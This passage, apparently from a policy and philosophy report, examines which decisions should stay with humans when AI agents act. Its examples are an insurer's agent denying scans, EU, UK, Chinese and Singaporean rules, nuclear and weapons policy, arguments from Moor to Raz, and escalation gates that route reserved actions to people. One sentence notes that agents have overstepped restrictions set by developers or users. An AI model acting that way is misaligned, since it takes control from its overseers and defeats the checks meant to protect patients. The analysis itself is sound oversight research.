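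The prohibition does not apply if automating the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to express their view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. To use sensitive data, including health records, in such a decision, the organization also needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

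Article 22 reserves the decisions it covers for humans by default, but where an exception applies, it works more like a right of appeal, because the machine decides and a person gets involved only if someone asks. That may be enough for people who know their rights and have time to use them, but it helps less when few people appeal, as with denied care.

Germany has legislated here, and its rule closely matches the insurer's reservation rule. Under section 37 of its Federal Data Protection Act, an insurer may decide a claim automatically if it grants what the customer asked for. It may also automate decisions that apply binding fee schedules for medical treatment, but if it then pays less than the customer claimed, the customer can demand that a person intervene. Unlike many disputes about medical necessity, a dispute about a fee schedule has a checkable answer.

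Since February 2026, UK organizations have generally been free to automate significant decisions under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the more restrictive British version of Article 22. They must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The earlier restrictions still apply to sensitive data, so an insurer that relies on medical records would face limits close to the EU's. The act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", which should stop organizations from avoiding the safeguards by having an employee click a button.

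The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. At present, an organization that relies on the contract exception may have to explain why a human could not have made the decision. The proposal would let it automate the decision even if a human could have made it. The part of the package that entered into force on July 27, 2026 amended the EU's AI Act, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. That part did not change Article 22.

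### Judging, nuclear launch and the use of force

Some rules reserve all decisions on a subject for humans, whatever the outcome and however routine the case. China's Supreme People's Court did this for judging in guidance issued in December 2022. Judges may use AI output for reference, but AI may not give judgment in their place, however advanced the technology becomes. Few official texts say so explicitly that a decision is reserved for humans regardless of AI's capability.

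The preamble to the EU AI Act states that the final decision in court "must remain a human-driven activity", but a preamble guides interpretation and creates no duty by itself. The binding articles classify AI systems that help judges research and apply the law as high-risk, and require that people be able to oversee and override them. According to The National Law Review, the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. National constitutions give firmer protection. Germany's, for example, entrusts judicial power to judges.

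As a matter of policy, humans decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In its defense authorization act for 2025, the US Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use them. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments recorded this in their written accounts of the meeting. This affirmation was not a treaty and created no means of verification.

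The 2024 affirmation covers the decision itself but doesn't mention the information behind it. If an AI system reports incoming missiles and the president has ten minutes to respond, the president still chooses, but only in Moor's narrow sense. The system's accuracy would also be unknown, since nobody could test it on real attacks.

Rules on conventional force leave more decisions to machines. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Commanders can exercise their judgment when they decide where, when and against what kind of target to activate such a weapon.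 The directive also sets up a review process for building and using these weapons.

In November 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

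Even if the two governments had written this down, the wording would have settled little. A person can be "involved" by choosing a target, approving one that software has chosen, or watching a screen with a stop button. "Under human control" could describe a weapon that attacks on its own, as long as an officer can switch it off. Directive 3000.09 is at least a published policy with definitions and procedures. The statements from Shenzhen are compatible with that directive, but also with much stricter rules.

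### Rules for agents in general

China has the most direct official text on which decisions agents may make. On May 8, 2026, its internet regulator, economic planning agency and industry ministry issued *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates it in full. Item 6 calls for clear boundaries between decisions "reserved exclusively for users", those that need the user's authorization, and those the agent may make autonomously. It also calls for users to keep the right to know what an agent does on its own and the final say over it.

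The Opinions do not assign any specific decisions to these groups. Geopolitechs asks in its commentary whether an agent may make payments, delete files or approve loans, but those examples do not come from the government. Meng, in *Innovation & Regulation as Inseparable Objectives*, translates the passage as covering various ways of deciding, "such as" these three, so the groups themselves may be only examples.

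Commentators describe the legal force of the Opinions differently. Meng, a lawyer, calls them a policy document but also writes that they give companies clear boundaries and a basis for enforcement. The text gives little support for that second description, since it contains no penalties or list of reserved decisions and calls for further research into policies and regulations on agents. The state news agency Xinhua calls them "guidelines" in *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), and Trivium China calls them "high-level opinions" in *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026). In China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, the lawyer Wang Xinrui treats them as support for an earlier government plan to spread the use of AI, with later legislation to settle common legal issues.

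Item 6 is best read as directing officials and standards bodies to set the boundaries, without yet setting them itself. Companies still have reason to take it seriously, because for sensitive sectors the Opinions have regulators determine where agents may be used, and provide for registration, testing and product recalls. Regulators in those sectors could develop a list of reserved decisions, one industry at a time.

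Item 6 also protects a different person than the laws described above do. If a health insurer deploys an agent, "user" most naturally means the insurer or its staff. Reserving decisions for the user would protect the insurer from its own agent but do nothing for the patient. China has a separate, binding rule for people in the patient's position. Article 24 of its Personal Information Protection Law lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on their rights and interests, and refuse to accept such a decision if it was made only by automated means.

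Singapore's framework gives more examples. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the government's announcement of the first version in January, presents it as guidance, so it has no more legal force than China's Opinions. The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), comes from the country's digital industry regulator. It advises organizations to define points at which an agent needs human approval, and suggests four kinds:

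- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making final decisions in healthcare or law
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments
- unusual behavior, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- actions that users choose for themselves, such as purchases above a certain amount

Taken literally, the first two would reserve many decisions for humans, since most useful agents send messages. The third is closer to deferral, because it depends on how the case compares with others. IMDA acknowledges that people cannot continuously oversee everything agents do at scale, and it lets each organization decide where human approval is worthwhile.

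The company examples in the framework show how broad an "approval" can be. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, has an agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director authorizes the records the agent may use, the rules for expense claims and a ceiling on the total transfer. The agent then works within those limits, and secure hardware blocks anything outside them. In China's scheme, this would be a decision that needs the user's authorization, even though nobody needs to decide on each employee's payment.

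Tencent's coding agent asks for approval before it edits a file, and that permission lasts for one session. Permission to run a command can be permanent for a project, although the system asks again if a later command looks suspicious. At the Singaporean recruitment company X0PA, agents provide scores and reasons, but human recruiters and hiring managers make both the shortlist and the final selection.

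IMDA also addresses situations that a reservation list leaves out. Its framework suggests blocking an action by default if no human supervisor can be reached, or if the action is of a new kind for which nobody has set a policy. Blocking is sensible when an agent tries to delete a database, but blocking approval for a scan harms the patient waiting for it. California's ban on delay applies only when an AI tool delays care on grounds of medical necessity, so it might not help a patient whose request was stuck because no reviewer was available. An insurer that adopted Singapore's default would therefore also need a deadline and a rule about what happens when it passes.

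The table compares the main rules. "Must decide" means that the rule's text gives the decision to a person, though it might still let that person simply follow a machine's recommendation.

| Rule | What is reserved | To whom | Must a person decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity | A licensed, competent clinician | Must decide |
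| EU Platform Work Directive, Article 10(5) | Restricting, suspending or ending a worker's account or contract | A human being | Must decide |
| German Administrative Procedure Act, section 35a | Decisions with discretion or a margin of assessment, and any that no law has opened to automation | An official | Must decide |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | A person with real influence on the outcome | Must take part, unless an exception applies; then usually on request |
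| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decisions that use sensitive data, with exceptions | A person with meaningful involvement | Must take part; for other significant decisions, on request |
| China's Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | Nothing in advance | Not specified | Only if the individual refuses an automated decision |
| Chinese Supreme People's Court guidance | Judgments in court | Judges | Must decide |
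| US nuclear policy | Carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons | The president decides and other people carry it out | Must decide and act |
| US Directive 3000.09 | "Appropriate levels" of judgment over the use of force | Commanders and operators | Not for each attack |
| China's Implementation Opinions | "User-only" decisions, not yet listed | The agent's user | Must decide those; has the final say over the rest |
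| Singapore's agentic AI framework | High-stakes and irreversible actions, as examples | A person chosen by the organization | Should approve; not binding |

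## Which reasons justify reservation when the system is accurate

California reserved denials for clinicians even though its legislators had read that AI can make far more accurate decisions than people. To test such a rule, suppose that an AI system makes fewer mistakes than the person who would otherwise decide, and that everyone knows it. The reasons for keeping the person that concern error then lose their force, but those that concern who decides hold however accurate the system is.

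This test separates reasons about error from reasons about who decides, but it doesn't measure their strength. Some reasons about who decides may be poor, and the risk of error may be decisive today.

### Competence, with one exception

Moor thinks that whether a computer should make a decision depends almost entirely on its competence, which has to be judged from evidence. The best evidence is its record of right and wrong decisions when the standards are clear. A bettor who keeps picking winners doesn't need to explain how. The decision-maker's reasons matter more when the standards are fuzzy, because the record is hard to score. Nobody can count a professor's "correct" grades, but a colleague can check the professor's justifications for them. The computer program MYCIN could also justify its drug recommendations, and experts in an early evaluation found 75% of the recommendations acceptable.

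Moor considers three general limits on computers and rejects each of them:

- *Computers should never make decisions that people want to make.* People enjoy choosing, and a computer that told them which shoe to put on first would make their lives worse. But if a computer chose medical treatments so well that it saved many lives, those lives would outweigh the wish to choose.
- *Computers should never make decisions that people make more competently.* Some work is so dull or dangerous that sparing people from it is worth some loss of competence.
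- *Computers should never make decisions that people cannot override.* Suppose computers drive much more safely than people, and accidents soar whenever people take over. It would then be better to stop people from taking over.

Moor's one exception is that computers should never decide our basic goals and values or how to rank them. We judge other decisions by these goals, which include human life, happiness and the search for truth, and we have no further goals by which to judge them. If a computer decided to promote its own welfare at the expense of ours, the decision could not be "right" by any standard we would accept. Moor thought this exception would limit computers very little, because people rarely change their basic goals.

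The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, wanted a much wider limit, though he saw no bound on how intelligent a computer could become. He thought a computer's experience of the world must differ from a person's, which would make its intelligence alien to some human concerns. In a book published the same year, he wrote that computers could make judicial and psychiatric decisions, sometimes "correct" ones, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

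Moor replies that an outsider can be competent. A foreign doctor may treat patients better than anyone in their community, and a computer that never catches an infection may still know how to cure one. If a computer justified its rulings with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice, people could examine those justifications and might find them as good as a judge's. Weizenbaum had not shown that a computer's reasons are always unacceptable.

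This is a good reply to the objection about competence, but Weizenbaum had another. He compared computer psychotherapy to prefrontal lobotomy, which "cures" some disorders but does terrible harm. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as objects. Researchers could test this claim about the effects of treatment by comparing the patients of human and machine therapists. Even if the machine gave more accurate advice, the objection would stand unless its patients turned out to see themselves much as other patients do.

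Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, disputes Moor's exception, arguing that it is impossible to keep computers from choosing values because values are intertwined with the decisions computers make. For example, suppose the insurer's rules cover a spinal scan once physiotherapy has "failed", and a patient's pain has fallen by a third after six weeks. An agent that decides whether this counts as failure is weighing the patient's pain against the cost to everyone who pays premiums, although nobody asked it to choose a value.

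Moor could answer that applying people's priorities is different from setting them. If the people who wrote the rule would agree on how it applies to this patient, their answer is a standard for measuring the agent's competence. But Johnson's point still holds when they never considered such a case or would disagree about it, because the agent would then be setting a priority that no person has set. A workable version of Moor's exception would therefore reserve unsettled questions of priority as well as explicit changes to basic goals, and it would need a way to detect when the agent has reached an unsettled question.

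### Reasons about error

Irreversibility is a reason to prefer whoever makes fewer mistakes, human or agent, because a doctor's mistake about urgent surgery is as permanent as an agent's. It is still a common argument for reserving decisions for humans, and Singapore's framework suggests human approval for permanent deletions and payments. Irreversibility does justify precautions whoever decides, such as a waiting period before a deletion takes effect. Before dropping it as a reason to require a human decision, the insurer would need evidence that the agent makes fewer mistakes on irreversible cases in particular, and that its mistakes do no more harm than a doctor's.

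Scale is a worry because an agent can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices. Audits can limit the damage. Suppose a faulty update makes 10% of the agent's denials wrong, and a doctor immediately rechecks one denial in 20, chosen at random. If the doctor recognizes every error, they will find the first one after 200 denials on average, of which 20 are wrong. If the doctor rechecks only one in 100, the average rises to 1,000 denials, of which 100 are wrong. An insurer could resolve the worry about scale by showing, perhaps with planted errors, that it finds faults this quickly and can reopen the affected cases.

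An agent can be accurate overall but make most of its mistakes on one group. If an insurer's agent wrongly denies 100 of 100,000 requests, but all 100 are among the 200 requests from patients with one rare disease, it is 99.9% accurate overall and wrong half the time for those patients. Measuring errors by group would reveal this. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate for one disease is below 2%, the insurer needs about 150 cases of that disease with no mistakes. Until it has them, it has a reason to send denials for those patients to a doctor, but not denials for everyone else.

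Cases where nobody can check the system's accuracy are harder, because the test assumes that accuracy is known. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the "track-record" argument for following a more accurate system. According to this argument, someone who is less reliable than an authority should replace their own reasons with its verdict, since mixing the two risks lowering accuracy. The argument depends on a track record, which nobody has for very rare decisions or for decisions whose outcomes never show who was right.

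Lange adds that AI systems lack some of the signs that help people notice when an expert is failing, such as hesitation and self-doubt. This is truer of image classifiers than of language models, which can express doubt and give reasons. But stated confidence is often a poor guide to accuracy, and a fluent justification may be no better.

People's accuracy on such decisions is usually unknown too, so someone who prefers a person must claim either that we know more about how human judgment fails, or that when accuracy is unknown we should favor a decision-maker who can be held accountable for the result. The first claim seems plausible for familiar kinds of decision, while the second is no longer about error. Only a record of checkable outcomes can resolve the worry about accuracy, and for some decisions that record will never exist.

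Lange proposes that people should normally defer to a system with an established advantage, but not when the question lies outside its tested domain, when it makes recurring errors, when a comparable authority disagrees, or when they have evidence the system probably missed. Under this rule, a doctor would monitor even an accurate agent and intervene in exceptional cases, but wouldn't have to make every denial.

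### Someone to answer for the decision

A slide in a 1979 IBM presentation said that "a computer can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make a management decision (*Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, Blog of the APA, 2023). Accountability justifies reservation even when a system is very accurate, because the system will still make some mistakes and someone must answer for them.

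Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose otherwise. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer specifies what it will do, and the operator accepts responsibility by using it as specified. A machine that keeps learning changes its own rules after it leaves the factory. If an elevator that has adapted to a building's traffic strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, neither its maker nor its owner could have predicted this. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control to be responsible, and calls this a responsibility gap.

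He doesn't think a human checker closes the gap. One of his examples is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. If every such machine came with an expert to verify its results, nobody would need the machine. An insurer does have doctors, so its problem is the cost of having them check the results.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow applies a similar argument to war. If an autonomous weapon commits what would normally be a war crime, the blame could fall on its designers, the officer who ordered its use, or the machine itself, but Sparrow finds none of these options satisfactory. He concludes that using such weapons is wrong, because a just war requires that someone can be responsible for the killing. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), he accepts that the theoretical case against them is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but still thinks it is strong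 enough to support a ban.

The best objection is that responsibility doesn't require control over each action. Managers are responsible for what their staff do, and owners for what their dogs do. An insurer that adopts an agent with a measured error rate of 0.1% can predict roughly how many patients it will wrong, though not which ones, and it accepts that number by adopting the agent. It can pay those patients and correct their cases. A human decision doesn't guarantee that someone is to blame either, since a careful doctor who makes an honest mistake may be blameless.

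A defender of the argument can reply that the doctor at least considered this patient and can say why the answer was no. Whether that matters depends on what purpose responsibility is meant to serve. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes culpability, moral accountability, public accountability, and active responsibility for making things go well. A named manager with the power to stop the agent can provide the last two without deciding any cases. But if moral accountability means giving the affected person one's own reasons, the manager can't provide it, because they can only report the agent's reasons.

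Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), trace much of this disagreement to an older one about how much attitudes such as resentment and gratitude matter. Someone who thinks responsibility is mainly about repairing harm will see little gap at the insurer, while someone who thinks a wronged patient needs a person to resent will see a large one.

Responsibility also involves being open to challenge. According to *The Limits of Computation*, Weizenbaum feared in 1972 that people would have no basis for disputing "what the machine says" if no human was responsible for it. Letting patients appeal to a doctor who is free to reverse the agent's decision meets this concern, at least for those who appeal.

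The argument from answerability therefore strongly supports naming a responsible person, but only weakly supports having that person decide. It doesn't support requiring only a signature. A doctor who signs 200 denials a day can take the blame for a system they neither designed nor control. Danaher cites the term "moral crumple zone" for people in this position.

### When a gap might be welcome

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some responsibility gaps are good because of tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and any decision leaves one unmet. For example, a doctor may have the time and equipment to save only one of two patients, aged 50 and 80. People facing such a choice can deny that the conflict is real, choose and bear the guilt, or hand the decision to someone else. Handing it over only moves the distress to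 another person, as society has done with content moderators, who look at traumatizing material so that others don't have to.

A machine could make such choices without suffering, assuming that AI systems feel no distress. But this relieves people only if they accept that no one is responsible for the choice. If they trace responsibility back to the doctor who switched the machine on, the doctor still bears the burden.

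Danaher considers the objection, from the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, that delegating a choice doesn't reduce one's responsibility for it. If a hospital's managers let a machine divide their budget and something goes wrong, they seem as responsible as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that people can be blameless for delegating a tragic choice even when they could not have been blameless for making it, and that it is often unfair to blame anyone for such a choice. He also accepts that companies might call a choice tragic to escape blame for something that profits them, and thinks society should try to prevent this.

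The insurer is a good example of that danger. Most denials of spinal scans aren't tragic choices, and the insurer saves money on each one. Danaher's argument is much better suited to an intensive care unit that is short of ventilators. Even there, it supports delegation only if the person choosing would otherwise be distressed, and some doctors may prefer that distress to the thought that no person made the choice.

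Danaher would delegate tragic choices only to a system that people are confident is reliable. That condition is hard to meet because he defines tragic choices as ones that decision-making can't resolve, so it is unclear what the system would be reliable at.

### What confidence means without a right answer

If careful doctors would split evenly over a request, the "right" decision could mean the one favored by most doctors, by the doctor on duty, or by the insurer's board after discussing the case. An agent's confidence might be well calibrated for one of these meanings and badly calibrated for the others. Even if it correctly predicts that 51 of 100 doctors would deny the scan, that doesn't show that denying it is right.

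In such cases a confidence threshold has nothing definite to measure. That alone isn't a reason to choose a human, who has no right answer to find either. A lottery would at least be impartial. Danaher agrees that public institutions should sometimes use one, but he thinks many choices call for an attempt to weigh the competing values.

The case for a human here depends on who is entitled to set priorities. When doctors agree about the medical facts but disagree about how much pain justifies a $1,000 scan, they disagree about values, and whoever settles the question sets policy for the people who pay premiums and the people who need care. Those people can reasonably ask that the decision be made by someone they can question, replace or regulate. Once that person has set the standard, an agent can apply it, and the agent's confidence is meaningful again because its decisions can be right or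 wrong by that standard.

This argument supports having a human decide once for each kind of dispute rather than once for each patient. If the insurer decides that doubtful cases should go in the patient's favor, the agent can approve all of them. A human needs to decide individual cases only where the relevant differences between patients are too varied to put into a rule.

### Public power

The legal philosophers Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel argue in *The Case Against Privatization* (2013) that only public officials can do certain things in the name of the state. Their main example is criminal punishment, where a private company might run a prison more humanely and cheaply, but its guards would not, in their view, be punishing anyone on the public's behalf. They argue that people who act in the state's name must defer to its judgment of the general interest, which officials and politicians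 form through a shared practice, so a contractor who reasons correctly about what the public needs is still acting on private judgment.

Dorfman and Harel's argument in that article is directed at private contractors, but it extends naturally to AI agents. It passes the test easily because it doesn't depend on how well the contractor performs.

Its weakest point when applied to AI is its reliance on deference. An agent might follow an agency's instructions more faithfully than any civil servant, and the agency could change the agent's behavior overnight. If deference is what makes an act the state's own, a well-designed agent's acts might meet that test more easily than those of a contractor with shareholders. A defender could answer that officials can also object to instructions, warn politicians about the consequences, and help form the judgment they defer to. An agent could report problems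 too, but that probably would not make it a participant in government.

The argument is therefore most convincing for acts such as imprisonment, where it matters to the prisoner and the public that the community itself is acting. It is weaker for routine administration, since few people would think a correctly calculated tax bill needs to come from a human official. It hardly applies to private insurers, although it might apply more to one that runs part of a public program such as Medicare Advantage.

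### A human judge

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson look for a defense of human judgment that would hold even as technology improves. They propose that in a democracy, the people who make decisions should themselves be subject to decisions of that kind. A judge who sentences a thief could, in principle, be tried for a crime one day. This reversibility means that equals judge each other, and it should make the judge think about being in the other's place. An AI system's role can't be reversed in this way, because it can't go to prison or need a spinal scan.

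*Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, grants that computers' decisions may be no worse morally than people's, but considers them fundamentally different. It argues that a person who has never felt pain could know only superficially that torture is wrong, and that the same would hold for a computer that isn't conscious.

One objection is that the roles are often reversible only in theory. A wealthy judge is very unlikely to face eviction, and an insurer's doctor may have excellent coverage. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can reply that the same laws bind the judge and would still do so if the judge's circumstances changed. This reply preserves equality of status but weakens the claim that reversibility changes how judges think.

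In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, another law professor, considers several possible grounds for such a right, including accuracy, the person's interest in participating and receiving reasons, and the effects on society. He finds that none of them justifies it in general. Human decision-makers can also be opaque and biased, and they often decide without hearing from the person concerned. He thinks a right to a well-calibrated machine decision would usually address the real problems better.

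Huq's alternative would satisfy someone worried about error or discrimination, but not someone who thinks a machine's judgment is an insult even when it is correct. That person has to say how many mistakes are worth accepting to avoid the insult. If the doctor errs in 2% of cases and the agent in 0.1%, guaranteeing every patient a human decision would cause 1,900 additional mistakes over 100,000 requests, and some of those mistakes would leave patients in pain.

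If a human decision is something the patient is owed, the patient can give it up, which reduces this conflict. One patient may want a doctor to consider the request, while another may prefer the more accurate agent or want an answer today. The argument therefore supports a right that patients can waive more strongly than a mandatory rule. Criminal trials may be different, because Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's reason concerns equality among citizens, and other citizens share the defendant's interest in that.

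### Choices worth making oneself

The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate when people would better follow the reasons that apply to them by obeying it than by relying on their own judgment. This supports deferring to an accurate system, and Lange cites Raz for the track-record argument. But in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz adds an independence condition, under which the authority has a claim to obedience only on matters where it is better to get the right answer than to decide for oneself.

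Most people would accept that some decisions should be reserved for humans even when an agent is accurate. An agent might predict better than a young woman which career or husband would make her happy. If she follows its instructions, she may have a better career or marriage, but she won't have chosen the course of her own life. This loss remains even if the agent is right, so it justifies leaving the decision to her.

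It is hard to tell which matters these are and how much the independence is worth. Moor's example of life-saving treatment shows that independence can be outweighed, at least when the difference in outcomes is large. It is also hard to say what should happen when people freely decide to delegate. If the young woman wants an agent to choose her career, forbidding it would override her own decision to protect her independence. A reasonable reply is that the condition limits only what others may impose on her. It rules out an agent that assigns careers to people, but she may still ask one for advice and follow it.

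The independence condition protects people's decisions about their own lives, such as a patient's choice between surgery and physiotherapy. It doesn't cover the insurer's doctor deciding on someone else's scan, because a doctor doesn't have the kind of personal stake in making that choice that would justify a worse one.

### What people want to keep for themselves

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, the November 2026 study mentioned earlier, asked 289 US adults who had used AI before which decisions are worth making oneself. The researchers wrote 45 scenarios in nine areas of life, and each participant evaluated one randomly chosen scenario from each area, for a total of 2,601 evaluations. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, on a scale from 0 ("none") to 4 ("the entire amount").

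Participants wanted the most automation in travel (average 2.40) and communication (2.37), and the least in mental health and emotional support (1.51). In that last area, 31.8% of answers were "none" and 10.0% were "the entire amount", compared with 10.4% and 21.1% for travel. Participants were divided on personal finance, where 18.7% chose "none" and 17.0% chose "the entire amount".

Trust in the AI agent predicted how much automation people wanted much more strongly than the wish to do something oneself did. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers found that each additional point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with 0.47 more points of desired automation. Each additional point of worry that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling was associated with 0.08 fewer points. Privacy concern had no detectable association with desired automation after the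 adjustment.

The study also asked people who wanted at least some automation to describe how the AI should work. Of the usable answers, 66.2% mentioned help or collaboration and 48.0% mentioned independent action by the AI, with some mentioning both. Only 8.8% explicitly kept a power of review, choice, approval or override. One participant, for example, wanted to approve any medical appointment before the AI confirmed it. Others may have taken that power for granted, since the question didn't ask about it. The researchers conclude that people often want to keep final authority, but the answers are at best suggestive evidence that this wish is widespread.

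The scenarios were also hypothetical, and 61.9% of participants had a positive attitude toward AI, so people with less experience of it might answer differently.

Even a perfect survey would be weak evidence of what should be reserved. The main question didn't say that the AI would do the task better than a person. A participant who refused to let it give emotional support may have expected bad advice and might accept an accurate system. The strong association between participants' answers and trust suggests that many answers reflect beliefs about error, though people can also distrust a system because of whose interests it serves.

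Preferences can also be mistaken or unfair to others. If most doctors wanted to keep deciding on scans, that would not justify the additional mistakes patients would suffer. The study mostly asked people about tasks in their own lives, where what they want is itself a reason. Someone who enjoys planning a trip, for example, loses something when an agent plans it. The independence condition protects this kind of choice. The answers are much weaker evidence about who should decide whether another person gets medical care, and they can't establish whether a patient is owed a human decision.

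### The insurer's three decisions

The insurer's agent might approve requests, deny them, or choose the coverage policy. Suppose again that the insurer has shown that its agent is more accurate than its doctors, including for patients with rare diseases, and that it audits the agent well enough to catch new faults.

| Reason for a human decision | Approvals | Denials | Coverage policy |
|---|---|---|---|
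| Error | Retired | Retired, except where accuracy remains unproven | Mostly inapplicable, because no record shows which policy is right |
| Someone must answer | A named manager is enough | A named manager is enough for most purposes, but a doctor could give personal reasons | People must be able to defend the priorities as their own |
| Public power | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply to a private plan | Applies to limits set for a public program |
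| A human judge is owed | Patients have no complaint | Some support, but patients can waive it | Weak, because no individual is being judged |
| A choice worth making oneself | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply to the doctor | Applies, if at all, to members choosing their own plan |
| No agreed right answer | A rule can favor the patient | Supports a human decision where no rule settles the case | Strong |

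Nothing in the table justifies reserving approvals for doctors. The patient gets the care, and the insurer can limit mistaken payments with a confidence threshold and audits.

The philosophical reasons don't fully justify the insurer's rule that a doctor must decide every denial. They justify a human decision when the patient wants one or when the request raises an unsettled question of priority. The insurer could protect patients who don't know their rights by making a doctor's decision the default and letting patients choose the agent instead. To require a doctor even for patients who prefer the agent, the insurer must also appeal to the risk of error. That risk is a strong reason while the systems' accuracy is largely undocumented, but it would be a much weaker one once independent auditors had shown the agents to be accurate.

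An agent's accuracy weakens the case for reservation least in coverage policy. An agent could correctly forecast what it would cost to cover spinal scans after three weeks of pain instead of six, and how many tumors doctors would find earlier. But whether the earlier scans are worth higher premiums has no right answer, and Moor's exception applies to that question on a small scale.

The insurer's policy includes its threshold for denials as well as the written coverage rules. As discussed earlier, that threshold depends on whether a wrongful denial counts as a $2,000 loss, which includes the patient's suffering, or only as the $100 it would cost the insurer. Calibration tests can't determine which figure to use. An agent that chose the figure would be deciding how much a patient's pain matters and how often a doctor checks the agent's own work. If people choose it, the agent can apply it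 to every request, but Johnson's problem returns whenever a request exposes a conflict they did not foresee. The insurer should then have a person resolve the conflict and add the answer to the rules.

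## How reservation lists fail

Even if the insurer has listed the decisions reserved for its doctors, software still has to recognize whether each of the agent's actions is on the list. A reservation applies no matter how confident the agent is in its answer, but applying it requires some confidence about whether the action is reserved.

### From an action to a person

An agent acts by calling tools, so a denial might take the form of a call to a tool named "update case" with the status "closed, criteria not met". Before a doctor gets to decide, four things have to happen:

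1. Software describes the action in terms a rule can use. Here it has to work out that closing the case means refusing a scan.
2. It matches that description to the list.
3. It stops the action.
4. It passes the decision to a doctor who is available and has the patient's records.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a system of this kind for consumer agents. A program sits between the agent and its tools. A language model reads each tool's name, description and input format, and labels what the tool can do, such as spend money, send information or delete something. The program then applies the user's rule for that label: allow the action, ask the user, or block it. If several rules match, the strictest wins. The model labels each tool once and doesn't look at individual calls, so at the insurer, an "update case" call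 that refuses a scan would get the same label as one that corrects a patient's address.

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a web-browsing agent whose developers mark each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is marked "always", so the user must approve it, while scrolling is marked "never". Clicking a button is marked "maybe" because it could open a menu or submit a payment, so a language model judges each click. This saves a lot of work on the easy actions but leaves all the difficult ones to the model.

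The third step fails if the agent can get around the stop. Agents have sometimes overstepped restrictions that their developers or users set, which is a reason to put the stop in software the agent can't change.

### Combining the list with a threshold

Since thresholds and reservations are compatible, several writers have proposed using both. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives a simple version, in which the agent escalates if its confidence is low, the action is irreversible, or the action is over budget. With a general list in place of irreversibility, the rule is:

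escalate if p < τ, or the action is on the list, or its cost exceeds B

Here p is the agent's confidence, τ is the threshold and B is the budget. Suppose the insurer sets τ at 0.96 for approvals and B at $50,000. The agent can approve a $1,000 scan at 97% confidence. It must refer every denial, because denials are on the list. It must also refer an $80,000 drug, even if it is 99.9% sure the patient qualifies. The budget is the easiest condition to check because it requires only arithmetic.

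*A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026) has the same structure. It sets separate thresholds for confidence, risk and authority, and a system may automate an action only if the action passes all three.

The list can also have more than one level. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) uses three. In its example, an agent prepares patients for hospital discharge. It may read charts and compare medication lists on its own. It may draft discharge instructions, but a clinician has to approve them. It may never sign discharge orders, send the instructions to the patient, or change standing medication orders.

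Another variant makes the required confidence rise with the severity of the action. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, let an agent act alone only if:

P(the action is authorized) ≥ α(R)

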